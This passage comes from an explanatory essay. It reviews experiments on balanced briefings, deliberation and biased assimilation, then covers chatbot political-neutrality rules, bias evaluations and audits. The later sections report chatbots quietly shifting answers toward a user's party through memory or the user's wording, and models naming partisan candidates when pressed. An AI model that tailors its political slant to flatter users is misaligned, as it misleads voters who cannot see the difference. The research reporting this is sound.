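The Tanzanian experiment was much larger and had a separate group that never took part in the discussion. Tanzania had found large reserves of natural gas off its southern coast in 2010, and the question was what to do with the gas and the money. Interviewers surveyed 2,001 adults in 200 villages and urban neighbourhoods across the country. In a randomly chosen half of these places, seven of the ten people surveyed in each then watched a roughly 30-minute video on the arguments for and against each policy. Four of those seven were also invited to a two-day Deliberative Poll in Dar es Salaam, and 370 of the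 401 people invited went.

The video replaced a printed briefing because many participants could not read. It went through the same kind of vetting. *How should Tanzania use its natural gas?* (Birdsall, Fishkin and colleagues, 2018) reports that researchers, industry representatives, civil society leaders and politicians from all three major parties contributed to the script and approved it.

Interviewers phoned the original sample again in the following months and reached 93% of it. *Deliberative Democracy and the Resource Curse* (Sandefur, Birdsall and colleagues, 2020) combines the answers into six scores and compares each group with people in places where nobody had seen the video. The table gives the differences, measured in standard deviations. The second column covers everyone invited to Dar es Salaam, including the few who stayed at home.

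| Outcome | Video only | Video and deliberation |
|---|---|---|
| Support for extracting and exporting the gas | −0.022 | 0.267 |
| Support for saving the revenue, not spending it | 0.009 | −0.036 |
| Support for paying the revenue to citizens in cash | −0.011 | −0.288 |
| Preference for spending on social services over infrastructure | 0.030 | 0.129 |
| Support for transparency and outside oversight | 0.016 | 0.141 |
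| Knowledge about the gas | 0.129 | 0.333 |

None of the five opinion effects in the video-only column is distinguishable from zero. For exports and cash payments, the estimates are also precise enough to rule out an effect even half as large as the full treatment's. Answers to the individual questions follow the same pattern. The supplement to *Democratic Deliberation and the Resource Curse* (Sandefur, Birdsall and colleagues, 2022) reports how important people thought it was, on a scale from 0 to 10, to pay some of the money directly to households with children or elderly members. The average fell from 7.4 to 6.1 among people invited to deliberate and went from 6.9 to 7.1 among those who only saw the video.

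Birdsall and colleagues, including Fishkin, sum up the experiment this way: "Deliberation altered opinions, while information alone did not." This is an accurate description of the averages. It doesn't establish the stronger claim that discussion, not information, caused the change, because the two groups did not have quite the same information.

The deliberators watched the video a second time just before their discussions, and they also learned more than the video-only viewers. Their estimated knowledge gain was 0.333, against 0.129 for the video-only viewers. That gap is hard to attribute to chance, although Sandefur and colleagues call the two gains statistically indistinguishable. The gap is wider in the 2018 analysis, at 0.467 against 0.141. The share of people who correctly answered where the gas was rose from 54% to 85% among deliberators, from 49% to 73% among video-only viewers,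 and from 48% to 67% in the untreated group. Opinions may therefore have differed partly because the deliberators absorbed the facts better.

The follow-up calls began two weeks after the deliberators got home, so an effect of the video that lasted only a few days would not appear in the results. The delay makes the calls a fair test of lasting influence but a poor way to find out what someone thinks an hour after reading a balanced answer.

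### Other citizens or the experts

In both experiments, "discussion" includes the expert panels as well as the small groups. Farrar and colleagues say they cannot tell how much of the change came from each. The difference matters for chatbots because they can answer questions, as a panel does.

The Tanzanian data weakly suggest that opinions shifted because of something all participants shared, such as the expert panels or the second showing of the video, rather than because participants persuaded one another. Participants sat in randomly assigned groups of about 15. If they were persuading one another, someone placed in a group that favoured cash payments should have ended up more favourable to them than someone placed in a sceptical group. Sandefur and colleagues found no sign of this on any of the four topics they tested, whether they looked at the whole group or only at its men, its richer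 members or its better-educated ones. The moderators' own opinions made no detectable difference either. However, the estimates of peer influence are imprecise, so some influence could have gone undetected.

If the panels caused much of the change in opinion, their balance matters as much as the briefing's. Birdsall and colleagues list ten panellists in Dar es Salaam. One was a politician from the ruling party, two worked in the president's planning office and one at the central bank. None is listed as representing an opposition party, although both major opposition parties supported some version of cash payments at the time. Support for cash payments then fell more than support for anything else. Other panellists may well have argued for the payments, and participants may have had good reasons to change their minds. Still, the politicians who helped to balance the video came from a wider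 range of parties than the panellists who answered questions about it.

### Making people think about the trade-offs alone

People who get information without discussion may ignore it, as some of the New Haven participants apparently did. *Testing the Benefits of Public Deliberation* (Minozzi, Kennedy and colleagues, 2023) addressed this by adding a group that had to work through the material alone. Fishkin co-authored both earlier experiments but not this one.

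The idea behind the solitary group comes from the political theorist Robert Goodin, who argued in 2000 that the valuable part of deliberation is the weighing of reasons inside a person's head. Conversation is useful because it prompts that weighing, so anything else that prompts it might work as well. Hugo Mercier and Hélène Landemore argue instead that people reason better when they have to answer someone who disagrees, since a challenge forces them to defend or revise their position.

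The experiment covered 402 people in three groups, all with access to the same background reading and videos on immigration reform:

- The public group (198 people) met online in moderated text chats of two to nine participants. For 45 minutes to an hour they went through the pros and cons of a path to citizenship, tighter border security and rules for employers.
- The solitary group (102 people) went through the same steps in a questionnaire, which made them spend a minimum time on each screen and say whether they could accept a policy's drawbacks.
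- The third group (102 people) got the same material but could skip it.

Minozzi and colleagues then asked 41 questions and put all the answers on a scale from 0 to 100%. The public group scored 5.8 percentage points higher overall than the group that could skip the material, and the solitary group scored 3.3 points higher than that same group. The difference between the public and solitary groups is statistically significant. The public group was more satisfied with the session (up 10 points, against 4 for the solitary group) and more inclined to report having learned something or changed their minds (up 9 points, against 5). On factual questions, the solitary group gained 7 points and the public group 4, but this difference could be due to chance.

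People who had to think about the trade-offs by themselves got more out of the material than people who were free to ignore it, and they did at least as well on knowledge as those who discussed it. This partly supports Goodin. It also weakens the case for concluding that reading has no effect because the briefing had none in New Haven. A chatbot could easily ask a user which drawbacks of a policy they would accept.

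But Minozzi and colleagues do not report whether support for policies such as a path to citizenship went up or down, which is the outcome that matters most here. Their nine measures cover satisfaction, knowledge, emotions, trust and whether people *felt* they had changed their minds. A pleasant conversation can leave people feeling open-minded without changing their views. The groups also differed in who stayed to the end, because the public group had to turn up at a fixed time. The researchers corrected for this with statistical weights, but these adjust only for the characteristics the researchers measured. About 81% of the participants had a college degree, so the results may not carry over to people with less practice at working through written arguments alone.

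### What follows for the precedent

Birdsall and colleagues' summary, that information alone does not alter opinions, fits the Tanzanian results and the New Haven results on tax sharing. It fits the New Haven results on the airport less well, because any change in opinion there had happened by the midpoint and discussion made no detectable difference. Sandefur and colleagues describe their findings as confirming those from New Haven, which is true of only one of the two issues discussed there. An older case study of a citizens' jury by Goodin and Simon Niemeyer, cited by Minozzi and colleagues, also counts against the summary, since most of the change in attitudes came before the jurors began their discussions. That study had no control group, so it deserves less weight than the experiments.

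A narrower summary is easier to defend, which is that balanced information seems to have little lasting effect on average opinion when people did not ask for it and do not have to do anything with it.

These results are mildly reassuring for anyone worried that chatbots will steer voters, because an even-handed answer may have little influence. But as in Manchester, a steady average could hide individual changes, including the hardening of some people's original views that one well-known claim about two-sided reading predicts. And because nobody in these experiments got a slanted briefing, the results can't show that a balanced text influences people less than a one-sided one, which is the comparison a company choosing between them would need.

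The same results are a problem for anyone who wants to rely on the reputation of Deliberative Polls. By the midpoint in New Haven, people who had received the tax briefing but not discussed it had learned few of the relevant facts, and their rankings of the options were only slightly more orderly than before. Their opinions could hardly be called considered. A balanced briefing could still be a legitimate influence when it does change opinions, but the large shifts in Dallas and elsewhere are examples of this only if the briefing caused them.

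An unchanged opinion may still be a considered one. After two days of discussion in Dar es Salaam, Tanzanians were as keen as before to spend the gas money soon, but that doesn't show they failed to think about it. Some people who watched only the video may also have weighed the arguments and kept their views. To find out, researchers would need to test whether people can explain the case against their own position, as well as whether their answers changed.

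Users can also ask a chatbot to explain or challenge a weak argument, so a chatbot falls somewhere between the briefing and the expert panel. None of the three experiments included a group that could question experts but not talk to other citizens, which would have been the closest match to chatbot users.

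## Experiments in which people read both sides alone

In New Haven and Tanzania, balanced information without organised discussion changed average opinion little. But the average would also stay steady if supporters and opponents of a policy each became more extreme after reading the same text. Psychologists reported this polarisation in 1979, and many researchers came to regard it as the normal outcome.

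### The capital punishment study

For *Biased assimilation and attitude polarization* (1979), Lord, Ross and Lepper recruited 48 Stanford undergraduates, half firmly in favour of the death penalty and half firmly against it. Each student read about two studies of whether the penalty deters murder. One compared murder rates in the same states before and after they adopted it, and the other compared neighbouring states with and without it. The researchers had invented both studies, one supporting deterrence and the other counting against it.

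For each study, the students first saw a card with the result, then read about the methods, along with criticisms and replies. They rated on scales from −8 to 8 how convincing the study was and how far it had changed their views.

Supporters of the death penalty rated the study that favoured deterrence 1.4 for convincingness and the other study −1.8. Opponents rated them −2.1 and 0.1, respectively. Lord and colleagues called this biased assimilation, meaning that people accept evidence that fits their views at face value and look for faults in evidence that doesn't. After reading the same two studies, supporters reported having moved 1.5 points towards the death penalty and opponents 1.7 points away from it.

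The students' first reactions fit this account less well. After seeing only a study's result, both camps reported moving toward it, even when it was unwelcome. They reported moving the other way only after reading the methods and criticisms, which gave them reasons to dismiss the study they disliked. This is a little worrying for balanced briefings, since a good briefing also gives readers an answer to every argument.

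Edwards and Smith (1996), in *A Disconfirmation Bias in the Evaluation of Arguments*, found that people spend longer on arguments that clash with their beliefs, try harder to refute them, and then judge them weaker. This can be reasonable, because someone with good reason for a belief also has some reason to doubt a study that contradicts it. Becoming more confident after reading evidence that points both ways is harder to justify.

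### Arguments from real campaigns

In *Motivated Skepticism in the Evaluation of Political Beliefs*, Taber and Lodge (2006) suspected that many later studies had failed to find polarisation because their materials were too dry to provoke participants. They ran two experiments with 262 students in total, using arguments on gun control and affirmative action from political parties and interest groups.

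Taber and Lodge had each student rate the strength of four arguments for a policy and four against it. They asked the students to set their feelings aside and told them they would have to explain the controversy to others. Students with strong feelings or a lot of political knowledge still rated the arguments on their own side as stronger. In another task, students could open eight of 16 hidden arguments, each labelled with its source, such as the National Rifle Association. Students tended to choose sources they agreed with.

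Taber and Lodge report that attitudes became more extreme after both tasks, especially among the most committed and the most knowledgeable students. The second task is closer to using a chatbot than to reading a briefing. A printed briefing gives every reader both sides, but a chatbot user can get a balanced first answer and then ask only about the side they liked.

### Reported change and measured change

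Taber and Lodge were unconvinced by the 1979 evidence of polarisation because it came from asking students how much their views had changed, rather than from comparing the views they gave before and after reading.

The two methods can give different results. Suppose a supporter of the death penalty puts herself at 6 on a seven-point scale both before and after reading. If a researcher asks how the reading affected her, she may still say she is now more in favour. Perhaps she remembers the study she liked better, or takes the question as a chance to say which side she is on. To answer accurately, she would have to recall her earlier view and work out what she would think now if she had read nothing.

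Polarisation has been much harder to find in before-and-after measurements. Miller, McHoskey and colleagues (1993) found it in people's self-reported changes on capital punishment, but Taber and Lodge list that study among several in which direct measurement did not show it. Kuhn and Lao (1996), in *Effects of Evidence on Attitudes*, concluded that people only occasionally move from a moderate position to a more extreme one after reading mixed evidence.

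Even a measured change may not be caused by the text, so researchers also need a control group. Taber and Lodge didn't have one, because all their participants read arguments on both issues. Their results are good evidence that people judge arguments in a biased way, but much weaker evidence that reading both sides makes people more extreme.

### What happened when researchers added a comparison group

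In *Does Counter-Attitudinal Information Cause Backlash?*, Guess and Coppock (2018) repeated the 1979 capital punishment experiment online and randomly varied which pair of studies people read. Some read one study on each side, as in the original. Others read two on the same side, two that were inconclusive, or one inconclusive study and one that took a side. *Errata*, a later list of corrections, gives the number of participants as 686 and leaves the conclusions unchanged.

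Participants who read one study on each side reported more polarisation than the Stanford students had. Supporters of the death penalty said they had moved 2.6 points towards it, and opponents said they had moved 3.1 points away. But Guess and Coppock found no polarisation when they compared these participants' final opinions with those of people who had read two inconclusive studies.

In a second experiment, 1,169 people each watched two videos about the minimum wage. Some saw one video for a higher minimum wage and one against, while a placebo group saw videos about routine legal requirements. The table shows how people who got both sides differed from those who got the inconclusive studies or the placebo videos, adjusted for their initial views and other characteristics. "Opponents" opposed the policy at the start, and "supporters" favoured it.

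| Question | Opponents | Moderates | Supporters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preferred federal minimum wage, in dollars | +0.60 | +0.46 | +0.49 |
| Support for raising the minimum wage (1 to 7) | −0.34 | −0.20 | −0.07 |
| Support for capital punishment (1 to 7) | +0.06 | None in the study | +0.19 |
| Belief that capital punishment reduces crime (1 to 7) | +0.30 | None in the study | +0.28 |

No row has a minus for opponents and a plus for supporters, the pattern expected if reading both sides had polarised people. Most of the differences are small enough to be due to chance. The exceptions, at the usual 5% threshold, are the higher preferred wage among both opponents and supporters, and opponents' stronger belief in deterrence. The rise in the preferred wage may not reflect persuasion, because some videos mentioned specific amounts that could have influenced the figures people typed in.

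Guess and Coppock found one less reassuring result when they paired videos for and against a higher minimum wage in four different ways. After one of the pairings, the standard deviation of people's preferred minimum wage was $4.28, compared with $2.77 in the placebo group. This wider spread could mean that some people reacted against the videos, or that everyone moved in the same direction but some moved much further than others. The spread was closer to the placebo group's after the other three pairings, and the mixed evidence on capital punishment did not significantly increase the spread of opinions on that subject.

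### The backfire effect

The backfire effect is the related but different claim that evidence *against* a person's view makes them hold it more firmly. Brendan Nyhan and Jason Reifler reported it in 2010, after showing people mock news articles that corrected false claims about weapons of mass destruction in Iraq.

Guess and Coppock looked for backlash against the evidence in the groups that got information on one side only, and in a third experiment with 2,122 Americans shortly after the 2016 mass shooting in Orlando. In that experiment, people who already favoured stricter gun laws became about seven percentage points less likely to support them after seeing evidence that such laws don't work. Across the three experiments, 23 of 24 estimates were in the direction of the information, though only 11 were statistically significant. The estimates are not independent, because the same people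 answered more than one question. An average for supporters or opponents can also hide a few individuals who reacted against the evidence.

Later tests have mostly failed to find the backfire effect. According to Guess and Coppock, Thomas Wood and Ethan Porter ran 36 versions of the 2010 experiment on a range of issues, and only one produced the effect. Coppock (2021) adds in *Persuasion in Parallel* that Wood and Porter later tested more than fifty factual corrections and found no backfire. The published version (2022) describes the effect as "rare to nonexistent".

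### Moving in the same direction without agreeing

Coppock argues more broadly that when opposed groups get the same persuasive information, they move in the same direction by roughly similar amounts. For example, he and two colleagues had people read a newspaper article by the Republican senator Rand Paul in favour of a flat income tax. In an online sample, support rose on a seven-point scale by 1.13 points among Republicans and 0.54 points among Democrats. Republicans therefore moved about twice as much, and Coppock accepts that the sizes sometimes differ. A typical text in his experiments changes opinion by about five percentage points, and a third to a half of the effect remains after ten days.

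These findings don't necessarily conflict with the Tanzanian experiment, in which a balanced video had no detectable effect on opinions. Most of Coppock's texts argue for one side, while the arguments in a balanced video partly offset each other. A small net effect could also have faded before the follow-up calls.

Biased assimilation and parallel movement are also compatible, because a reader can judge an article to be poor and still come away slightly more favourable to its conclusion. Coppock thinks earlier researchers mistook people's dislike of a message for a failure to be influenced by it.

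In *Conversation Among Critics* (Coppock, Mutz and colleagues, 2023), five political scientists discuss questions the book leaves unanswered. Diana Mutz asks how parallel movement could lead to consensus, and James Druckman agrees that the original gaps between groups would largely remain. In Dallas, by contrast, the partisan gap narrowed on most of the polarised proposals, so something about the weekend there may have brought the parties closer, which reading does not usually do. Druckman also points out that Coppock did not measure people's motives or study how they search for information, so Coppock cannot rule out biased reasoning.

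Coppock sets aside group cues, meaning information about which party or group supports a policy, because they can push opposed groups in opposite directions. John Sides raises the problem that much political information outside the laboratory contains these cues. The same arguments could therefore have a different effect if a chatbot names the party behind each one.

### When one side has the better arguments

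Even if a balanced text does not polarise its readers, whether its two sides cancel out depends on how persuasive each one is.

Suppose that a town is considering limits on building at its edge, and that residents rate the idea at 4.0 on average on a seven-point scale. Hearing only that the limits would protect open countryside would raise the average by 0.6. Hearing only that they would push up house prices would lower it by 0.6. If the two effects simply add up, residents who hear both arguments stay at 4.0:

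4.0 + 0.6 − 0.6 = 4.0.

Now replace the argument about house prices with a weaker one, that voters don't understand planning well enough to decide. On its own, this lowers the average by only 0.1. Residents who hear it together with the argument about countryside end up at 4.5:

4.0 + 0.6 − 0.1 = 4.5.

Both versions give one argument on each side, but the second raises support by half a point.

If opposed groups move in parallel, the second version takes supporters from 5.5 to 6.0 and opponents from 2.5 to 3.0, and the gap between them stays at 3.0. If the groups polarise, supporters might go from 5.5 to 6.0 while opponents go from 2.5 to 2.0. With equal numbers in each group, the average would stay at 4.0 while the gap grew to 4.0, so researchers need to look at the groups separately.

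The political scientists Dennis Chong and James Druckman studied this kind of competition in experiments published in 2007, one of them about limits on urban growth. Most earlier researchers had shown people a single frame, which presents an issue by stressing one consideration, such as the countryside or cost. Chong and Druckman used a strong and a weak frame for each side, in different combinations. They found that competition changed the influence of frames without removing it, and that a frame's strength mattered more than how often people saw it. In 2010 they reported that competing messages tended to neutralise each other when people received them together. When days or weeks separated the messages, most people gave more weight to the latest one.

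The 2010 result supports putting both sides in the same answer. If a chatbot makes the case for a policy on Monday and the case against it on Thursday, its user may end up leaning against the policy, even if the two answers are equally good.

The 2007 result makes it hard to judge a text's even-handedness by its effect on opinion. A text that presents both sides can shift opinion because its author chose a weak argument for one side, which is a slant. It can also shift opinion because one side has better arguments, in which case a text that left opinion unchanged might have hidden the difference. Researchers can't tell which happened from the size of the shift. A "strong" frame also isn't necessarily a good argument, because strength in these experiments means how persuasive people find it, and an appeal to fear can be very persuasive. Someone still has to read the text and judge whether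 each side's informed supporters would recognise their best case in it.

### A page written by citizens for voters

In most of these experiments, researchers chose or invented the material. The Citizens' Initiative Review, which Oregon first used officially in 2010, lets researchers test balanced statements about real ballot measures. A panel of 20 to 24 citizens spends four or five days studying a measure and hearing from advocates and experts, then writes a one-page statement of its key findings and the main arguments for and against. Oregon prints the statement in the pamphlet it sends to every voter, so many people read the result of a deliberation they took no part in.

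*Who Learns from Deliberative Minipublics?* (Ársælsson and Gastil, 2025) combined 13 experiments on these statements from Oregon and four other states, with 10,872 respondents. In the month before an election, researchers showed the statement to some registered voters who had not yet voted. Others saw nothing or only the official voter guide. Everyone then judged whether factual claims about the measure were true or false and said how sure they were. Scores ran from −2 for a confident wrong answer to 2 for a confident right one.

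The share of confident correct answers was higher among people who read the statement than among those who did not, by about ten percentage points for white respondents and about seven for Hispanic respondents. Black and Asian respondents also gained slightly less than white respondents, and people on middle incomes gained slightly more than some of those with higher and lower incomes. Ársælsson and Gastil found no significant differences by sex, age, education or interest in politics. An earlier analysis of the same experiments suggested that Democrats and Republicans learned equally.

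Less educated and less interested voters, who are hard to recruit for Deliberative Polls, gained as much as others, which is encouraging. Minority respondents gained less, which is harder to explain. They had less faith in deliberation on average, but accounting for this did not reduce the difference. Ársælsson and Gastil suggest that some readers may have doubted whether a mostly white panel would represent them, but they did not test this directly.

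The gains in knowledge are modest, and the experiments were a favourable test. Respondents answered questions about claims in a statement they had just seen, and the issues were more often technical than moral. Some of the comparison group saw nothing, so part of the gain shows only that a page of information is better than none. The 2025 analysis covers factual knowledge, not whether readers' opinions moved or whether they understood the arguments against their own side.

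Still, unlike many of the New Haven participants, these readers learned something from a balanced page without joining a discussion. The voters answered questions right after reading, not weeks later, so they are the closer comparison for what a chatbot's user learns from an answer.

Gastil's *Can Voters Trust Each Other?* estimates that the review, which produces a single page, costs about $75,000 per panel. Oregon's law provided no money for it, and when Gastil wrote, no official panel had met there since the 2016 election. A chatbot can produce a page with the same headings for almost nothing, but without a panel of citizens questioning both sides first.

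### Two sides on a settled question

Experiments suggest that false balance misleads readers. Graham Dixon and Christopher Clarke tested this in 2013 with news articles about the claim that vaccines cause autism, which the evidence does not support. People who read an article presenting both sides became less certain that vaccines don't cause autism, and were more likely to think that experts were divided. The article could misinform readers even if it stated nothing false itself, because they could take the equal space given to each side as a sign that both had equal support.

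One possible remedy is to tell readers which side most of the evidence supports. John Cook, Stephan Lewandowsky and Ullrich Ecker tested this in 2017 with articles on climate change. Articles that gave contrarians and climate scientists equal voice lowered readers' estimates of how much scientists agree, especially among supporters of free markets. But this effect largely disappeared when people first read either a statement of the scientific consensus or an explanation of how such coverage misleads.

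However, telling readers how many experts take each side may not keep opposing comments from misleading them. In experiments that Derek Koehler published in 2016, participants learned how many economists on a panel agreed or disagreed with various statements. Some also read a comment from one economist on each side. They perceived less agreement among the experts than participants who saw only the counts, and they were worse at distinguishing issues on which economists largely agreed from those on which they were split.

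Koehler's result suggests that a chatbot would be safer answering a settled question by starting with what the evidence shows, then describing the dissenting view as a minority position and explaining why most experts reject it. The result also suggests that the chatbot should not give the two views matching paragraphs and add a sentence about the consensus at the end.

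## What chatbots are told to do on political questions, and what audits find

The organisers of a Deliberative Poll can revise a briefing until advisers on both sides accept it. An AI company can't check each answer before a user reads it, so it writes general rules, trains its chatbot to follow them, and tests samples of the answers. OpenAI and Anthropic publish their rules, and both ask for something close to even-handedness on contested political questions. Outside researchers audit chatbots by sending them a set of questions and scoring the replies.

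### What OpenAI asks of ChatGPT

OpenAI publishes its rules in a document called the Model Spec. In late October 2026 the company reorganised it around five values, including honesty and faithfulness to what people intend, and explained the change in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*. According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values*, the model may take a side when asked, but should otherwise approach questions objectively. It should also avoid telling people what they seem to want to hear, which researchers call sycophancy.

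The demand for objectivity is older than the five values. TechRadar's *OpenAI just updated its 187-page rulebook* describes a section headed "Assume an objective point of view" in an earlier version. There, OpenAI asks the model to describe the significant views on a contested question fairly and to make clear how well the evidence supports each. If the evidence settles a question, the model should give the answer. A chatbot that followed this rule would not produce anything like the two-sided articles on vaccines and autism that misled Dixon and Clarke's readers. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, Mowshowitz (2026) judged the new version similar in substance to the previous one.

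Objectivity is only the default, which applies when nobody has told the chatbot to be balanced or to take a side. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) ranks instructions by authority. Root rules, which mostly forbid serious harms, come first, and nobody can override them. OpenAI's rules for particular products come next, followed by instructions from developers who build on the model, and then instructions from users. Guidelines come last, and the model may drop them if the context suggests it should. A student preparing for a debate can therefore ask for the case against a wealth tax and get only that, whereas a printed briefing still includes the opposing column even if readers skip it.

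The new version also has several pages on using what the model knows about a user from past conversations. In Mowshowitz's summary, the model should adapt to this information without reading too much into it, and do so silently or naturally where possible. That is sensible when a vegetarian asks for a recipe, but harder to defend when a voter asks about tariffs, because the voter can't tell that a neighbour would have got an answer with a different emphasis.

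### What Anthropic asks of Claude

Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution*, published in January 2026, is the main statement of how Claude should behave. Anthropic wants people across the political spectrum to be able to see Claude as fair. Claude should give balanced information on political questions, prefer neutral terms to loaded ones, and make the best case for most viewpoints if asked. It should generally keep its own political opinions to itself unless asked, as most professionals who deal with the public do.

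Anthropic asks Claude to give several perspectives on questions that lack an empirical or moral consensus. Where the facts are clear, Claude should state them accurately, even if the topic is politically sensitive. Businesses that build products on Claude can change some of these defaults.

Both companies therefore distinguish settled facts from contested questions in roughly the same way Fishkin and Luskin do for briefings. Both also leave room for a chatbot to give advice when asked, which a briefing never does. The Los Angeles voter whom Claude advised to choose Karen Bass had asked for advice, so the answer was not an unsolicited opinion. Both companies concede that their models don't always behave as the documents describe.

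### The US order on "ideological neutrality"

In July 2025 President Donald Trump signed an order called *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*. It tells federal agencies to buy language models, the programs behind chatbots, only if they meet two principles. The first, "truth-seeking", requires truthful answers to factual questions and acknowledgment of uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory. The second, "ideological neutrality", bars developers from deliberately building partisan or ideological judgments into a model's answers unless the user asks for those judgments or can readily see them. The order's main example of an ideological dogma is diversity, equity and inclusion.

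The order binds agencies and, through their contracts, the companies that supply them. It does not regulate ChatGPT's or Claude's answers to the public. But a company that sells much the same model to the government and to everyone else has a reason to meet the government's standard in both markets.

Some journalists think this is already happening. Fortune (2025) presented Anthropic's announcement of its work on even-handedness in the context of the administration's campaign. The Decoder's *Anthropic steers Claude to acknowledge conservative positions* goes further, reporting that Anthropic's training rewards answers that respect "the importance of traditional values and institutions" and treating this as a concession to current political demands. The timing makes that plausible, but it isn't strong evidence about motive, because an even-handed chatbot that respected progressive values would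 have to show traditional values and institutions the same respect under any government.

The order's idea of neutrality is also narrower than even-handedness. It bans only slant that a developer put there deliberately, but a model can pick up slant from its training data without anyone intending it. The order also does not require a model to give both sides of a contested question.

### How the companies test for bias

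Anthropic tests Claude with pairs of prompts that make matching requests from opposite political sides. One prompt might ask for an essay in favour of a $15 minimum wage, and the other for an essay against it. Another AI model then compares the two answers. The pair passes if both essays are equally well argued, and fails if, say, one request gets three developed paragraphs and the other gets a few bullet points and a warning. The grader also scores whether the answers acknowledge opposing views and whether Claude refused to help.

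The Decoder reports that Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 97% for even-handedness, Claude Opus 4.1 95% and Claude Sonnet 4.5 94%. Newer models have since replaced all three. An AI grader might share the slant of the answers it grades, particularly if the same company built both. According to *Anthropic Releases New Evaluation Showing Claude's Political Even-Handedness*, Anthropic had other models, including OpenAI's GPT-5, repeat the grading, and released the prompts and method so that others could check them.

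OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) describes a different test, with about 500 questions. Each topic has five wordings, ranging from emotionally charged conservative language through neutral to emotionally charged liberal language. A question about border policy might call migration an invasion in one version and call the border police racist in another. An AI grader marks ChatGPT down for presenting political opinions as its own, amplifying the user's angry language, covering only one side, dismissing the user's view, or refusing to answer without good reason.

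A press article, *OpenAI wants to stop ChatGPT from validating users' political views*, objects that OpenAI never defines "bias" and only lists behaviours it wants to stop. A list of faults can be a good working definition, with the advantage that others can argue with it, but a low score then means only that ChatGPT rarely shows those faults. OpenAI's estimate that fewer than 0.01% of real ChatGPT responses show signs of political bias is less informative than it looks, because it counts all responses, most of which have nothing to do with politics.

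Both tests score how a chatbot treats the two sides, not whether its claims are true. A chatbot that wrote equally good essays for and against the claim that vaccines cause autism could pass a paired test, even though this would be false balance. The prompts are also scripted, rather than written by people whose earlier conversations the chatbot remembers. In *A Practical Definition of Political Neutrality for AI*, Stray (2025) proposes asking people instead. An answer would count as neutral if the same share of people on each side said it fairly included their view, and if that share was as high as possible.

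### An audit in users' own accounts

Many outside audits have the same limitation as the companies' tests. Researchers send their questions through an API, the interface that software developers use, and so bypass much of what shapes an answer in the ordinary app. The Algorithms+Elections Project points out that the app adds its own instructions, search tools and memory. For that reason, the project ran its audit in the accounts of 160 ChatGPT users in Texas, Ohio, Michigan, Iowa and Maine, which all had competitive Senate races. The results are still preliminary.

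A browser extension sent each question four times, twice with ChatGPT's memory on and twice with it off. The researchers repeated the questions because ChatGPT never gives exactly the same answer twice, and they needed to know how much its answers differ under the same setting. The questions covered the candidates' positions, the administration's record, local election news, and voting advice. One asked whom to vote for in the Texas Senate race if the cost of living mattered most. The two AI judges rated each answer on a scale from −3 (favours the Democratic side) to +3 (favours the Republican side).

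Memory shifted answers towards the user's own party by 0.10 standard deviations, which is less than a tenth of a point on the judges' scale. If the shift is the same size in both parties, a Democrat and a Republican who ask the same question get answers about 0.2 standard deviations further apart than they would without memory. The researchers found no substantial difference in the sources ChatGPT cited or in its tone, so the shift seems to come from what the answers emphasise, which a user would have trouble noticing.

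The researchers also found that an answer with memory and an answer without it differed in slant by 0.12 standard deviations more than two answers without memory differed from each other. So memory changes the slant of answers, but the change could be towards balance or away from it. The finding therefore does not quite support the researchers' claim that personalised answers "contain more partisan slant".

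In one of their examples, the participant was a Republican in Ohio whose main concern was the price of prescription drugs. The judges scored the answer at −1.5 without memory and at 0 with it. For a Democrat in Michigan whose main concern was protecting democracy, the score went from 0 without memory to −3 with it, and the answer with memory recommended the Democratic candidate. Both answers moved towards the user's party, but only the Democrat's became less balanced, so distance from zero matters more for judging even-handedness than the direction of the shift.

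When users asked ChatGPT directly whom to vote for, the judges found an outright recommendation in only 2 of 576 answers, both with memory on. By default, ChatGPT avoided recommending a vote almost as consistently as a briefing does.

The audit could understate the effect of personalisation. Even with memory off, a chatbot often has access to a user's name and rough location, so the comparison answers were not completely impersonal. The participants were also willing to install an extension that read their ChatGPT replies, so they may not be typical users.

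### When only the wording changes

A user's choice of words can reveal a political view to a chatbot even if it has no stored memory of the user. In *Framing the Narrative*, Macmillan-Scott, Jacobs and colleagues (2026) tested how much this matters with POLI-SHIFT, a set of questions on ten contentious topics in the United States, Britain and Australia. They put the questions to ten language models, three closed and seven open-weight, which means anyone can download and run them.

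In one part of the experiment, the researchers wrote each question twice, changing only the politically contested words. One version might refer to "undocumented migrants" and the other to "illegal immigrants". The change in wording reversed which side the model supported in 16.9% of pairs for open-weight models and 4.2% for closed models. ChatGPT and most other widely used chatbots run on closed models, so the lower figure is more relevant to most users.

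Some of these reversals may be noise, because a nearly neutral model can lean either way from one run to the next. But noise would not consistently push answers in one direction. The models' positions differed between the two wordings by an average of 0.74 points on a five-point scale, shifting towards the side that usually uses each wording.

The difference was larger, at 1.14 points, when the researchers built a political assumption into the question, such as that immigration puts pressure on public services or that it helps the economy grow. This result is harder to interpret because a person could consistently believe both things. A model that mildly agrees with both assumptions would score 4 out of 5 each time, but the researchers reverse the score for the anti-immigration statement to 2, so the model appears to have moved by two points. Macmillan-Scott and colleagues acknowledge that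 part of the difference may reflect agreement with the assumption rather than a change of position on policy.

They also gave the models short biographies of the user. When a biography identified the user as liberal, every model with enough data shifted in the liberal direction, and conservative biographies had the opposite effect. The user's stated ideology mattered far more than race, gender, age or education.

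POLI-SHIFT and the Princeton audit found effects in the same direction, but the effect sizes are not comparable. Macmillan-Scott and colleagues asked models to take positions and scored those, while the Princeton researchers scored the slant of ordinary answers, most of which took no position. A chatbot whose underlying position shifts with the user's wording may still give a fairly balanced answer if its maker has trained it to keep that position out of the text.

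### When the user insists on a name

To test what happens when a user won't accept a balanced answer, researchers at the design studio Convovo asked two models whom to vote for in nearly 500 midterm races. They told the models to name one candidate in each race and not to hedge. Grok 4.7, from SpaceXAI, chose the Republican in 92% of its answers, and OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol chose the Democrat in 97%. Bot Mutiny's *Grok, GPT Midterm Picks Split by Party, Study Finds* (2026) relays these results from a TechCrunch report on the study.

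The prompt didn't say what the voter cared about, so it gave neither model a reason to prefer one party. The district's partisan lean made only a limited difference. GPT chose the Democrat in 57 of 67 heavily Republican districts, and Grok chose the Republican in 47 of 72 heavily Democratic ones.

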